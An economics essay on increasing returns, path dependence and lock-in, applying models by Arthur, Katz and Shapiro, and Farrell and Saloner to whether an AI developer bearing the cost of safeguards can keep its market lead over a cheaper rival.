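# Increasing returns and path dependence: can an early leader with higher costs keep its place?

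## The question and the terms it depends on

*Increasing returns* occur when the payoff from an option rises as more people adopt it or as firms produce more of it. A telephone, for example, is useless to its only owner but becomes more useful as other people get one. An early lead therefore gives a product an advantage, which may let it hold off a rival that would have won if both had started together. Economists study this as *path dependence*, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on tastes and technology. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, give the example of a country where most people would mildly prefer to drive on the right. One early driver keeps left, perhaps to avoid a puddle. Others see him and decide that left is the safe side. Soon everyone drives on the left, which is sensible for each of them given what the rest are doing.

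Suppose an AI developer leads its market. It has trained its system to hold certain values and keeps safeguards around it, so each answer costs 110 to produce. A competitor does the same job without the safeguards for 100. The extra 10 is the leader's *value overhead*, meaning the extra cost or lost performance that an AI system or firm bears because of its values or safeguards. The leader is the *incumbent*, the product, firm or system currently in front, and the competitor is the *leaner rival*. The supermarket that most people in a town use is in the same position if it pays its staff well above the going wage and a discounter that pays the minimum opens across the road. How large an overhead can the incumbent carry, and for how long, before the rival takes its place?

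The 10% overhead is an assumption, though not an unreasonable one. According to the investor-news site Longport, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that one safeguard, a classifier that screens for information about biological weapons, adds about 5% to the cost of running the company's models. This is the company's own figure, reported secondhand, and it leaves out any sales lost when the system refuses a request. However, the price to customers rises by a smaller percentage than the running cost, because running the model accounts for only part of the price. If it accounts for half, a 10% overhead adds 5% to the bill.

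### Why competition should remove the extra cost

The ordinary expectation is that the overhead will not last. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave this expectation an evolutionary form. Firms that make money survive and those that lose it disappear, whether or not they calculate well or even aim at profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, although no traveller has learned anything or changed course. *Selection*, in this sense, is the process by which competitors that perform better for their cost grow and the others shrink. A street of ten restaurants undergoes selection when the expensive ones with bad food close.

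In the AI case, the lower-cost rival can charge 105 and earn 5 on every answer. The incumbent loses customers if it charges more and loses 5 an answer if it matches that price. Alchian also saw that an industry can cut a cost even if no single firm does. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he will not change his workforce. The firms that happen to use less labour still have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the industry ends up using less labour.

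His argument is weaker than its reputation, however, for reasons he gave himself. A firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the largest possible profits, and its survival depends on how it compares with its actual competitors. If every AI developer bore the same 10% extra cost, selection would not remove it. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, add that selection can work only on kinds of behaviour that some firm already practises, so a leaner rival must already exist. They also report their own work in which prices depend on which firms are producing, so that the ranking of firms by profit keeps changing and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

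Increasing returns give a more direct reason for doubt. Suppose each customer gets a benefit worth 15 from using the system that most other people use. The incumbent must charge at least 110 to cover its costs, and the rival at least 100. At those prices, customers stay with the incumbent because its price less the benefit is 95. If the benefit were worth 5, they would leave. In this simplified case, the leader can keep its place only if its extra cost is no larger than the benefit customers get from using the most popular system. The economist Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how chance early adoptions can create such an advantage. In practice, a rival with patient investors can sell below cost until it has a following of its own.

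### Where the advantage of being in front comes from

Four things usually go under the heading of increasing returns, and they protect an incumbent in different ways.

A *network effect* arises when each user of a product benefits from its other users. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2004) separates direct effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, as when a computer with many owners attracts more software and so becomes more useful to each of them. The advantage depends on a product's installed base, the number of users it has now, but Klemperer notes that even a large installed base gives little advantage when products are compatible.

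*Learning by doing* means that costs fall or quality rises with cumulative production or use. A plumber, for example, installs the hundredth boiler faster than the first. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts a developer's costs by 10%, and an incumbent's costs would be 10% higher than a rival's if both had the same experience. With twice the rival's experience, the incumbent has costs of 99 to the rival's 100, which hides its disadvantage. If the two then produce at the same rate, the ratio of their experience moves towards one and the disadvantage reappears.

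Economies of scale depend on current output, whatever happened before. A newspaper pays for its newsroom once, so the cost per copy falls with every copy it prints. A rival that wins half the readers gets the same saving as the incumbent, however long the incumbent has been in business.

A *switching cost* is what a user loses by moving from one product to another, apart from any difference in quality or price, such as the bother of closing one bank account and opening another. It often appears in the same list, but it differs in that someone who has never had a bank account faces no switching cost at either bank. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how existing customers find it hard to change suppliers even when another supplier becomes more efficient. New customers are free to choose, and switching costs can work against a large incumbent in competing for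 them. If the incumbent must charge everyone the same price, it is tempted to set a high one to profit from its existing customers, and an entrant can then win the new customers with a lower price. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect and concludes that under it large shares tend to shrink. In a market where most of next year's users have not yet signed up with anyone, switching costs alone do little to protect the leader.

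How much any of this helps the incumbent depends on its *head start*, its lead in users, output or time when the rival enters. A café has a head start if it has spent a year gaining regulars before another opens next door. The market may then go through *tipping*, a rapid move of the whole market to one option, as when a group of friends abandons one chat app for another within a week. Expectations drive much of this, because people join a network they expect to succeed, which makes it succeed. If they come to expect the incumbent's network to fail, they can leave it as quickly as they joined.

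*Lock-in* is a state that small changes in payoffs can no longer overturn. Where everyone drives on the left, for example, no motorist would switch to the right for a slightly better view. Liebowitz and Margolis use the word more narrowly, for being stuck with something inferior when people know of a better option and could switch with little expense or effort. The first, neutral sense is more useful here because whether a lead lasts is a separate question from whether it should. *Multi-homing* is the use of several competing products at the same time, like carrying two credit cards. It weakens most of the leader's protections, since a user can try the lower-cost rival without leaving the leader.

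### Two kinds of cost in an AI's values

People who work on AI safety call the overhead an *alignment tax*. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it in its entry *Alignment tax* as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI, where "aligned" means roughly that the system pursues the goals its makers intended. This definition combines two costs that behave differently under competition.

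Giving an AI chosen values has two kinds of cost. The first is the cost of getting it to hold any chosen values, which includes researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback, months of delay before release, and whatever ability the system loses in training. The second comes from the content of the values. An AI negotiator that will not lie sometimes loses a deal to one that will, even if teaching it honesty was free. A vegetarian restaurant has both costs. It must find a cook who follows its recipes, and it cannot sell steak however good the cook is.

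The two kinds of cost can be told apart by asking what gap with the rival would remain if training were perfect and free. That gap is the cost of content. The biological-weapons classifier adds to both kinds: better engineering could make the same screening cheaper, but it could not recover the revenue from requests the developer has decided to refuse.

The EA Forum entry credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with two responses to the tax: getting people to pay it, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it with methods that are easier to align. Research can in principle bring the cost of pointing close to zero. It can do much less about the cost of content, because a developer that removes the restriction has changed the values. Unless customers will pay extra for an honest negotiator, someone has to bear the loss.

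The timing of the costs also matters. A developer that spends a fixed sum on training values into its model can spread that sum over more users as it grows, so the cost per user is small for a large incumbent. A charge of 10% on every answer grows with sales and doesn't shrink per answer. A delay before release doesn't raise the cost per answer, but it shortens the head start.

### When a lasting lead is a mistake

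Liebowitz and Margolis argue that whether the market has gone wrong when an early leader holds off a lower-cost rival depends on the degree of path dependence. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguishes three degrees and counts only the third as an error.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice determines the outcome, but this is harmless because no better option was available. For example, someone might part his hair on the left on a whim and keep parting it there for life.

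In second-degree path dependence, people regret the outcome, but only in hindsight. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with a hypothetical example about home video formats, though they don't think VHS was actually inferior. In the example, buyers settle on VHS when nobody could know that Betamax would later become the better format, so they choose as well as anyone could at the time.

Third-degree path dependence leads to a worse outcome that was avoidable. It would have occurred if most buyers had preferred Betamax from the start, but a slim early lead for VHS had led the whole market to adopt it because no buyer knew that the others preferred Betamax too. It would also occur if everybody knew today that a joint move to Betamax would repay its cost, but nobody moved first.

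Only the third degree fits what economists mean by market failure, which is that the market missed a feasible arrangement that would have left people better off. If no better path existed, the market missed nothing. If a better path existed but nobody could have recognised it, calling the outcome a failure compares buyers with an all-knowing planner. If people know of a better option but moving everyone would cost more than it would bring, staying put is the right choice, because the costs of moving count like any others. The third degree covers cases in which someone knew of a better option, or could have found out, and a worthwhile change was possible. Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare, since whoever has the knowledge can usually make money from it, for instance by buying the rights to the better technology cheaply and subsidising its first users.

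Puffert, an economic historian who thinks path dependence matters a great deal, replies that his side never based its case on avoidable error. Its examples mostly involve imperfect foresight, and the economist Paul David had already argued in the 1980s that a market may settle too soon, before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. Puffert also points out that the three degrees leave out how rewards are divided between winners and losers. His reply seems right for the AI case, because an incumbent can keep or lose its place under any of the three degrees, and the outcome matters a great deal to its owners, users and rivals.

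The degrees are still useful because Liebowitz and Margolis define the third by total social benefit, which includes people who are not customers. A market that stays with the incumbent is therefore not necessarily stuck with an inferior product, even if the rival does the same job for 10 less. For example, a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people who don't buy the product. Switching to a rival without that safeguard could make every buyer slightly better off and the world worse off, in which case it would be a mistake for the market to leave the incumbent.

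### What it is that survives

"The incumbent survived" can mean that the firm kept its position, that the product design stayed in use, or that the costly values lasted. Any of these can happen without the others. Klemperer recounts that Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors to stop other manufacturers from selling blades that fitted them, so the firm outlasted its designs. The QWERTY keyboard, whose merits economists still dispute, outlasted the early typewriter whose jamming it was partly meant to reduce. An AI developer can, with almost no effort, put a new model with different values behind the same product name, and users keep their accounts and habits.

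Values can also outlive the firm that first bore their cost. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms have in common, often without knowing which parts caused the success, and he explained conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios this way. Rivals that imitate a leading developer might copy its safeguards along with everything else. They might just as easily leave the safeguards out, and a copy is more likely to spread if it omits something useless to its maker.

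A firm can keep its position by giving up its values, and this combination is the easiest to overlook. In the example above, the incumbent's network is worth 15 to each customer and the leaner rival charges 100, so the incumbent can charge up to 115. It earns 5 on each answer if it keeps the overhead that comes with its values, and 15 if it drops that overhead. The network retains customers equally well in both cases, so increasing returns allow the firm to keep its values but give it no incentive to do so.

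How much of that room the firm has depends partly on who finances it. A developer that funds itself only needs to stay in profit, so a profit of 5 is enough. A developer that relies on outside investors faces a harder test. In the limiting case Blume and Easley describe, financial markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event, and investors forecast correctly. Investors would then give no capital to a firm that fails to maximise profit, so it would never produce. Real investors forecast badly and some of them care about safety, but an incumbent that must keep raising money has to explain to them each time why it is giving up 10 of profit.

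## Arthur's model of adoption: how an early lead can decide the outcome

In the last example the incumbent's network was already worth 15 to each customer. Arthur's model addresses how such an advantage builds up and which firm gets it. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall thought that when several firms all have falling costs, the market goes to whichever "first gets a good start", but he couldn't determine which firm that would be. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled the growth of a market as a series of separate choices made in random order, and kept a running count of them. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it came out as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a commentary called *Competing Technologies, Increasing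 Returns, and Lock-In*, the social scientist Scott Page writes that Arthur turned a rule economists had thought general, that markets choose the best technology, into one that holds only under certain conditions.

### One choice at a time

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Suppose they are two AI systems that offices buy when their old software gives out. Law firms (Arthur's R-type) prefer A, which writes better prose, and software firms (his S-type) prefer B, which writes better code. There are equal numbers of each. An office has to choose on the day its old software fails. It takes whichever system is worth more to it that day and keeps it for good. The worth of a system depends on the office's own taste and on how many offices have already chosen it:

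| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm (R) | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Software firm (S) | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

nA and nB count the offices that have chosen each system so far. The a and b terms stand for taste, so aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. Each earlier adoption adds r to a law firm's payoff and s to a software firm's. Returns are increasing if r and s are positive and diminishing if they are negative.

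Puffert gives a numerical version adapted from the 1989 article. Each system is worth 10 to the offices that prefer it and 8 to the others, and every ten adoptions of a system add 1 to its value, so r and s are both 0.1. The first law firm to arrive gets 10 from A or 8 from B, and picks A. If B had 50 adopters and A had 20, a law firm would get 12 from A and 13 from B, and would choose B even though it prefers A.

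Only the order in which buyers arrive is random. An observer doesn't know when each office's software will fail, so from the observer's point of view the next buyer is equally likely to be a law firm or a software firm. Arthur uses the term "historical small events" for events that affect the outcome but lie outside the observer's knowledge.

### The lead as a random walk

Let d be A's lead, nA − nB. While the lead is small, each arriving law firm raises it by one and each arriving software firm lowers it by one. The lead therefore follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings in a fair coin-tossing game.

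Increasing returns put a limit on each side of this walk. A software firm gives up its preference for B when aS + s·nA is greater than bS + s·nB. Rearranging, this happens when

d > (bS − aS)/s

which in the numerical example is (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20. By the same reasoning, law firms go over to B once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r, which is also 20. Beyond either limit the coin-tossing stops. If A leads by 21, both kinds of office choose A, which lengthens the lead and makes A more attractive still. Arthur calls these limits absorbing barriers. In an unlimited market the lead reaches one of them with probability one, after which a single system takes all the new business and its share of the market approaches 100%. If law firms and software firms arrived in strict alternation for ever, the market would stay divided, but that has probability zero.

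Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In the model, offices that abandon their favourite then choose whichever system is behind, so the barriers push the lead back towards zero and keep it within about 20 permanently. After a million sales, a gap of 20 is negligible, and each system has almost exactly half the market. With constant returns (r and s both zero), there are no barriers. Each office buys its favourite and the lead varies at random, but the shares still settle at half each because the lead tends to grow much more slowly than total sales.

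The chance that A wins under increasing returns follows from the fairness of the coin. Since neither side has an edge, the lead at the end, averaged over many repetitions, must equal the lead at the start. Write U for the upper barrier, L for the distance from zero down to the lower one, and p for the probability that A wins. Then pU − (1 − p)L = d, so

p = (d + L)/(U + L)

If the two start level, d is zero. Putting in the two barriers and tidying up gives

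p = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]

With the numbers above, this is one half. If law firms preferred A by 4 instead of 2, it would be two thirds, because B would need a larger lead before they would choose it.

### Adding an overhead and a head start

Now suppose that A carries a value overhead, which takes an amount c off its payoff for every office. Law firms get 10 − c from A at the start and software firms get 8 − c, while B's payoffs stay as they were. A's barrier moves up to 20 + 10c, since software firms need more persuading. B's barrier moves closer, to a lead of 20 − 10c, since law firms need less. If A starts with a lead of d somewhere between the barriers, its chance of taking the market is

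p = (d + 20 − 10c)/40

The table shows the results for several overheads and head starts. It uses invented numbers for illustration and counts an exactly indifferent office as having abandoned its favourite.

| A's head start | No overhead | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
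| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

An overhead of 1, a tenth of what A is worth to its keenest early customers, halves A's chance of winning when A and B start even. A head start of ten adoptions restores it, because ten adoptions are worth 1 to each customer and so offset one unit of overhead. To be certain of winning, A needs a lead large enough to make up for both its overhead, c, and the software firms' preference for B, which is 2. That takes (2 + c)/0.1 adoptions.

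In a fair random walk, the average number of arrivals before the contest ends is the distance to one barrier multiplied by the distance to the other. With an overhead of 1 and a head start of 20, that is 10 times 30, or 300 offices. Until the contest ends, the incumbent gets about half of the new business, and the two systems appear to share the market.

Under constant returns, the same overhead of 1 would harm A much less. Law firms would still get 9 from A against 8 from B, so A would permanently keep half the market. It would lose that half only if the overhead rose above 2. An incumbent with a modest overhead and loyal customers may therefore prefer a market without increasing returns, unless it already has a lead. Without a lead, it would have a one-in-four chance of winning the whole market under increasing returns, instead of a certain half under constant returns.

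These odds depend heavily on the mix of new offices. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a paper on simulation methods, gives the formula for unequal numbers of the two types, which is the same as for a gambler with a biased coin. With an overhead of 1 and no head start, A's chance is 25% when arrivals are even, about 87% if 55% of new offices are law firms, and about 0.2% if only 45% are. In that last case, even a head start of 20 raises A's chance to just 13%, compared with 75% when arrivals are even. A small tilt matters this much because it affects every arrival, whereas the head start counts once. For a developer with costly safeguards, having slightly over half of next year's customers like its product may matter more than being ahead today.

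### Four properties

Arthur lists four properties that choice under increasing returns typically has. Under diminishing returns none of them holds.

The outcome can be inefficient, with the market settling on the worse option although everyone chooses sensibly. Arthur's 1989 example, which Puffert also reproduces, needs only one kind of customer. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. The first person takes A, and so does everyone after, because B has no adopters and stays at 4. Had people chosen B, it would have drawn level with A after 30 adoptions. After 90 it would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A after the same number.

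The inefficiency is milder in the overhead example. If A wins with an overhead of 1, law firms are better off by 1 than if B had won, and software firms are worse off by 3, so the average customer loses 1. This calculation leaves out the effects of A's safeguards on outsiders.

Arthur's second property is inflexibility. Once the lead is past a barrier, a small tax or subsidy can't shift the market, and the push needed gets larger with every sale. Arthur warns that a government would find it hard to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy to the loser does nothing and a large one drives out the winner. He advises tilting the process at the outset. An overhead acts as a tax on A, so its timing matters just as much. If A takes on an overhead of 1 when it has no lead, its chance drops from 50% to 25%. If it waits until it leads by 100, it loses no customers, and on these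 payoffs it could bear an overhead of nearly 8 before the first software firm left. A developer could read this as a reason to get ahead first and add the safeguards afterwards, but the model can't show whether the developer would still want to add them by then.

The outcome is also unpredictable. An observer who knows every taste and every payoff can calculate that A has a 25% chance of taking the market, but not whether its eventual share will be close to zero or close to 100%. Forecasts of that share do not improve as the market grows until the lead nears a barrier.

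The fourth property is dependence on small events, or *non-ergodicity*. Under diminishing returns, almost any order in which adopters arrive leads to the same half-and-half split, so early accidents have no lasting effect. Under increasing returns, the order determines which technology wins. A technology's dominance is therefore poor evidence that it was better to begin with. Arthur thought that petrol cars and the QWERTY keyboard might dominate because of such accidents, but he wrote in 1983 that nobody had yet shown that these properties apply to the actual economy.

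### Assumptions that carry the result

Some of the simplifications are harmless. Arthur says that the same qualitative results hold for more than two technologies and for unequal numbers of the two types of adopter. In a finite market the lead may never reach a barrier, so lock-in is likely rather than certain.

Tastes matter more. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, argue that when two products are close substitutes, most people only slightly prefer one over the other. In their simulations, they replaced the two types with a bell-shaped spread of tastes, and the early period of random wandering disappeared because even the second adopter might follow the first. Weak tastes make an overhead more harmful to a newcomer but less harmful to a leader. If nobody has any preference, an overhead of 1 loses A the whole market when its lead is under 10 and has no effect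 when its lead is over 10.

Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to all, with no owner to set prices or promote them. This rules out the subsidised start that Liebowitz and Margolis would expect B to get. The offices don't look ahead, because each one's payoff depends only on past adoptions and it can't delay buying to see which technology wins. Arthur adds in the 1989 article that lock-in can become more likely when adopters form rational expectations about later choices.

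The model also assumes that offices never choose again, so nA can only go up. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits an AI subscription least well. It is reasonable for learning by doing, since a developer keeps what it learned from a customer who has left, but a network effect shrinks when users leave. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel point out that real adopters remain free to pick the less popular option, so a run of such choices could reopen a locked market. They therefore define lock-in in terms of probability. In their simulations, a market counts as locked when its chance of returning to equal numbers falls below 0.01%, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

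The basic model also favors the incumbent by assuming that nothing A learns helps B. Arthur notes that barriers still appear when one technology benefits from adoptions of the other, but it takes a larger lead to reach them. If half of the benefit from each adoption spilled over to the rival, a lead of ten would be worth 0.5 instead of 1. With an overhead of 1, A would then need a lead of 60 instead of 30 to be certain of winning, and a head start of 20 would give it a 50% chance instead of 75%. Rivals in AI learn from one another's published methods and products, so a correction of this kind seems necessary.

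The model also measures the lead in absolute numbers, so 20 extra customers count for as much in a market of a million as in one of a hundred. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, suggest that new buyers find it hard to notice a lead that is small as a percentage, and will then follow their own tastes. Suppose buyers respond only to a lead of at least 20 percentage points. After 10,000 sales, that is a lead of 2,000, while a fair random walk will typically have moved about 100 from zero. The barriers therefore widen faster than the lead typically grows. Arthur allows that the market may never lock in if the barriers widen quickly enough. If such a market does lock in, it will probably do so in its first few sales.

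### When the returns level off

The most important assumption for an incumbent with an overhead is that returns rise for ever. If payoffs rise in a straight line, a large enough lead can protect any overhead. A lead of 100 protects an overhead of 8, and a lead of 1,000 protects one of 98, which is absurd for a product that was initially worth 10. Most sources of increasing returns run out, as when a plumber learns little between installing his nine-hundredth boiler and his thousandth.

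Arthur also saw that if the gains from learning are exhausted, the situation gradually comes to resemble constant returns, and both technologies can share the market. An overhead changes the result further. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but the benefit stops growing at 30 adopters, so that it never exceeds 3, and A has a head start of 100 offices, more than three times the number it needs for the full benefit.

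With an overhead of 0.5, a newly arrived software firm gets 10.5 from A and 10 from B, which has no users yet. It chooses A, as does every later firm, so A keeps the whole market.

With an overhead of 1.5, the software firm gets 9.5 from A and chooses B. Other software firms follow, until B reaches the 30 adopters it needs to offer the full benefit too. Law firms still prefer A, by 11.5 to 11. The market splits in half, and A's lead of 100 matters less each year.

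If the overhead is 2.5, software firms choose B from the first day, while law firms choose A for a time. Each new B customer makes B more attractive to law firms, and after the twenty-fifth, which takes about 50 arrivals, they start choosing B too and A gets no more new customers. A head start of a million customers would have made no difference, because the benefit to A's customers had stopped growing at 3 long before.

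In general, the incumbent can keep every customer only if its overhead is smaller than the largest benefit a lead can bring minus the preference some customers have for the rival, which here is 3 − 2 = 1. If its overhead is higher, it can still keep the customers who prefer it, provided their preference is larger than the overhead. Otherwise it eventually loses all new business, however far ahead it was. In a real market, it is therefore useful to estimate the largest benefit a lead can bring, and the number of users is a poor guide to that.

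Increasing returns can also disappear altogether, for instance when a new technology makes the old network irrelevant. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel switched them off in simulations of 500 adopters after the market had locked in, and shares drifted back towards half each. They conclude that lock-in lasts only as long as the increasing returns do. Similarly, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff set s to zero for the software firms whenever A passed two thirds of the market, and the market always returned to balance. This follows almost directly from the model, because with s at zero the barrier (bS − aS)/s is infinitely far away. They also report that only weakening the winner's network effect, even by orders of magnitude, is unlikely to undo a lock-in. An incumbent whose network benefit vanishes is back under constant returns. On the payoffs used here, it then keeps half the market if its overhead is below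 2 and wins no new customers if it is above 2.

An incumbent can survive above the ceiling only if nobody wants to be the rival's first customer. Suppose every office were a law firm, and A's overhead were 2.5 with the benefit still capped at 3. Each office would get 10.5 from A and 8 from an empty B, so all of them would buy A, even though B would give them 11 once it had 30 users. The incumbent would be safe with any overhead up to 5. But a rival with money could pay the first 25 offices to join, giving 2.5 to the first and a little less to each one after. This would cost about 33 in total, roughly three times what the system is worth to a single customer.

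## Models with firms that set prices and users who look ahead

In Arthur's model nobody owns the technologies, so no rival can pay its first 25 customers to adopt one. Most products do have owners, who can lose money on early customers and earn it back from later ones. Buyers also look ahead. Someone choosing between two chat apps cares more about which one their friends will use next year than about how many people use each one today.

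### Expectations that make themselves true

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built a model around buyers' expectations of how large each firm's network will be. A buyer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product would be worth to that buyer if it had no other users, and v(y) is the value added by a network of y users. Each additional user adds value, but less than the one before. Buyers first form their expectations, then firms decide how much to sell, and then buyers choose. In equilibrium, the expectations must turn out to be right.

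Several outcomes can pass this test with the same costs and tastes. Suppose two firms have no production costs. The keenest buyer would pay 10 for either product on its own, the next buyer 9, and so on. Each user adds 2 to the value of a network, up to a total of 12. A firm's price is 10 + v − z, where v is the value buyers expect its network to have and z is the two firms' combined sales. If everyone expects only the first firm to sell, it does best by selling 11 units at a price of 11. Because nobody expects the second firm to have users, it could sell only at a price below zero, so it stays out and the expectation proves correct. If everyone expects an even split, each firm sells about 7 units at a price of about 7, and that expectation also proves correct.

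Buyers' expectations alone can therefore keep the expected leader in place despite an extra cost of up to 2 per sale, which is a sixth of the price it would then charge. If the extra cost is c, the leader cuts its sales to 11 − c/2, and the rival can't get started until those sales fall below 10. The other firm would have the same protection if buyers happened to expect it to win.

### Ten users and a better rival

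A smaller example shows what it takes to change such expectations. Ten users are all on the incumbent's system, and each gains 1 from every other user of the same system. On its own, the incumbent's system is worth 7 to a user and the rival's is worth 10. For now, both firms charge the same price. If the systems differ only in the incumbent's safeguards, the difference of 3 is the incumbent's value overhead. An extra cost of 3 that the incumbent passed on in its price would have the same effect.

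Each user now gets 7 + 9 = 16. A user who moves alone gets 10 and loses 6. If all ten moved, each would get 10 + 9 = 19 and gain 3. Economists call it *excess inertia* when nobody moves although everyone would be better off if all did.

Farrell and Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) showed that an industry can't get trapped in this way if its members have identical preferences and complete information about one another. If the ten users decide in turn, with one chance each, the tenth would certainly follow the other nine. The ninth knows this and would follow the first eight, and so on back to the first, who switches because everyone else will, so no one has to be paid to switch.

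The chain breaks if the first user isn't sure that the others like the rival's system. Moving brings 19 if they follow and 10 if they don't, compared with 16 for staying, so the first user has to be more than two-thirds sure. Ten users could all prefer the rival and still stay where they are, each waiting for a sign from the rest. Talking to one another would help, but Farrell and Klemperer stress that people find it hard to coordinate in practice. People often fall back on tradition, as in the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two people who try to meet in New York and both go to Grand Central Station at noon. In a market, falling back on tradition means staying with the incumbent.

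Users can also leave too early. Suppose two of the ten can't move, perhaps because their other software works only with the incumbent. If the remaining eight move together, each gets 10 + 7 = 17, a gain of 1, while the two left behind drop from 16 to 8. The movers gain 8 in total and the others lose 16, but the movers have no reason to count that loss. This problem is called *excess momentum*. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, trace both problems to a base of existing users and a transition that takes time. The first people to move bear most of the temporary incompatibility, which holds the change back. Once the change succeeds, the people who stayed are left on a network with few users.

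### Paying the first three users

If users move one at a time and look only at where the others are now, the rival has to compensate each early mover for their loss.

| Users who have already moved | Next user gets by staying | Next user gets by moving | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | none |
| 9 | 7 | 19 | none |

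Paying the first three users a total of 12 tips the market, because the fourth user is then indifferent and every later user gains by moving. The total payment needed to dislodge the incumbent falls as the overhead rises, from 20 if the overhead is 1 to 6 if it is 5.

The rival can recover the 12 it pays out by charging modest joining fees to the last six users, who together gain 42 from moving. In *Adoption of Information Technology Under Network Effects*, the first firm to enter uses such "divide-and-conquer" pricing, and the late adopters bear the cost. But the rival has to know whom to pay because, as Farrell and Klemperer point out, a subsidy becomes expensive when the seller can't target it accurately. If the rival had to offer the first user's terms to everyone, it would pay 60.

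Users who look ahead will also worry that the rival will raise its price once they have switched. With all ten on the rival's system, a user who left by themselves would fall from 19 to 7, so the rival could raise its price by nearly 12 without losing anyone. Each user would end up with little more than 7, less than half of what the incumbent gave them, so they will want some assurance before they move. According to a summary of later work by Katz and Shapiro on the teaching site Living Economics, the new firm can provide it by opening its system to independent suppliers, whose competition keeps later prices down, or by putting something valuable at risk. IBM's personal computer did well against an established system partly because buyers expected a product with IBM's reputation behind it to succeed.

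Weyl and White (2014), in *Let the Right “One” Win*, go further and argue that a well-designed price can remove the users' coordination problem. They build on a scheme by Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt in which the price rises with the size of the network. In the example, the rival could set its price, relative to the incumbent's, at the number of fellow users minus 7. A lone user would receive 7, and a user with nine others would pay 2. Either way the user ends up with 17, more than the 16 from staying, so the others' choices no longer affect the decision. All ten join, and the rival collects 20.

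The rival in this version never pays a subsidy, but it has to be able to. In its worst case, exactly four users come and each is owed 4, so it can make the promise only if it has 16 or has investors who would lend it that much. Weyl and White conclude that in the models they study, network effects alone never lock in a less efficient incumbent, however strong they are, though differences between the products still can.

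Weyl and White argue that an entrant can displace an entrenched firm only if it has capital and can keep enough of the later profit to justify spending it. Esperanto is their example of a product that fails the second condition. It is easier to learn than English, but nobody owns it, so nobody has had a reason to pay people to learn it. Investors must also be able to recognise the better product, or they won't fund it. They list AltaVista, AOL, Blockbuster and MySpace as evidence that entrenched firms do fall. These cases show that a leader in a network market can lose its place, but the list leaves out the leaders that survived, so it can't show how often this happens.

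Whether firms own the competing technologies affects which one wins. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) uses the term *sponsor* for a firm that owns a technology and will invest in promoting it. If neither technology has a sponsor, the one that is better today is likely to dominate. If only one has a sponsor, Katz and Shapiro find that it may win even if it is inferior. If both have sponsors, the one that will be better tomorrow has the advantage. An incumbent can therefore be hurt now if buyers expect its overhead to grow, or helped now if they expect better engineering to remove it. This result depends on the kind of superiority. In one variant of the model in *New Network Goods*, a firm's edge is temporary, such as a successful launch campaign, and the firm that buyers prefer first keeps its lead.

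### How the incumbent can respond

The incumbent's simplest response is to cut its price. A cut of 1 for all ten users costs it 10 but raises the rival's bill by only 4, from 12 to 16. It does better to make counter-offers only to the users the rival approaches, because every 1 it pays them adds 1 to the rival's bill. Farrell and Saloner found that even a temporary price cut can permanently prevent entry, because the customers who join in the meantime enlarge the base that the entrant has to overcome. An entrant can announce its product early so that buyers wait for it.

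Long contracts may be cheaper for the incumbent than price cuts. Users who move together each gain 3, minus 1 for every user who can't move. If the incumbent has three of the ten users under contract, the other seven gain nothing by leaving, even if they all leave together. With an overhead of 5, it would need five users under contract. Challengers can use contracts too. When Microsoft entered the games console market that Sony led, it signed exclusive deals with game producers.

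The incumbent can also refuse to make its system compatible with its rival's. If users of the two systems could deal with one another freely, a user who moved alone would keep all nine connections and gain 3 at once, so the incumbent would lose its protection. This fits Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model, in which firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare, and firms with small networks favour it.

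Finally, the incumbent may benefit from having several rivals. Suppose two equally good rivals compete for the ten users, and early movers alternate between them. Together the rivals then have to pay 16 instead of 12 before anyone will move without being paid, and the one that loses will have spent its share for nothing. Farrell and Klemperer call this *splintering* and cite the 56k modem. According to one study, adoption stalled while two equally good standards competed, until an international standards body issued a third.

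### Patience and the length of the contest

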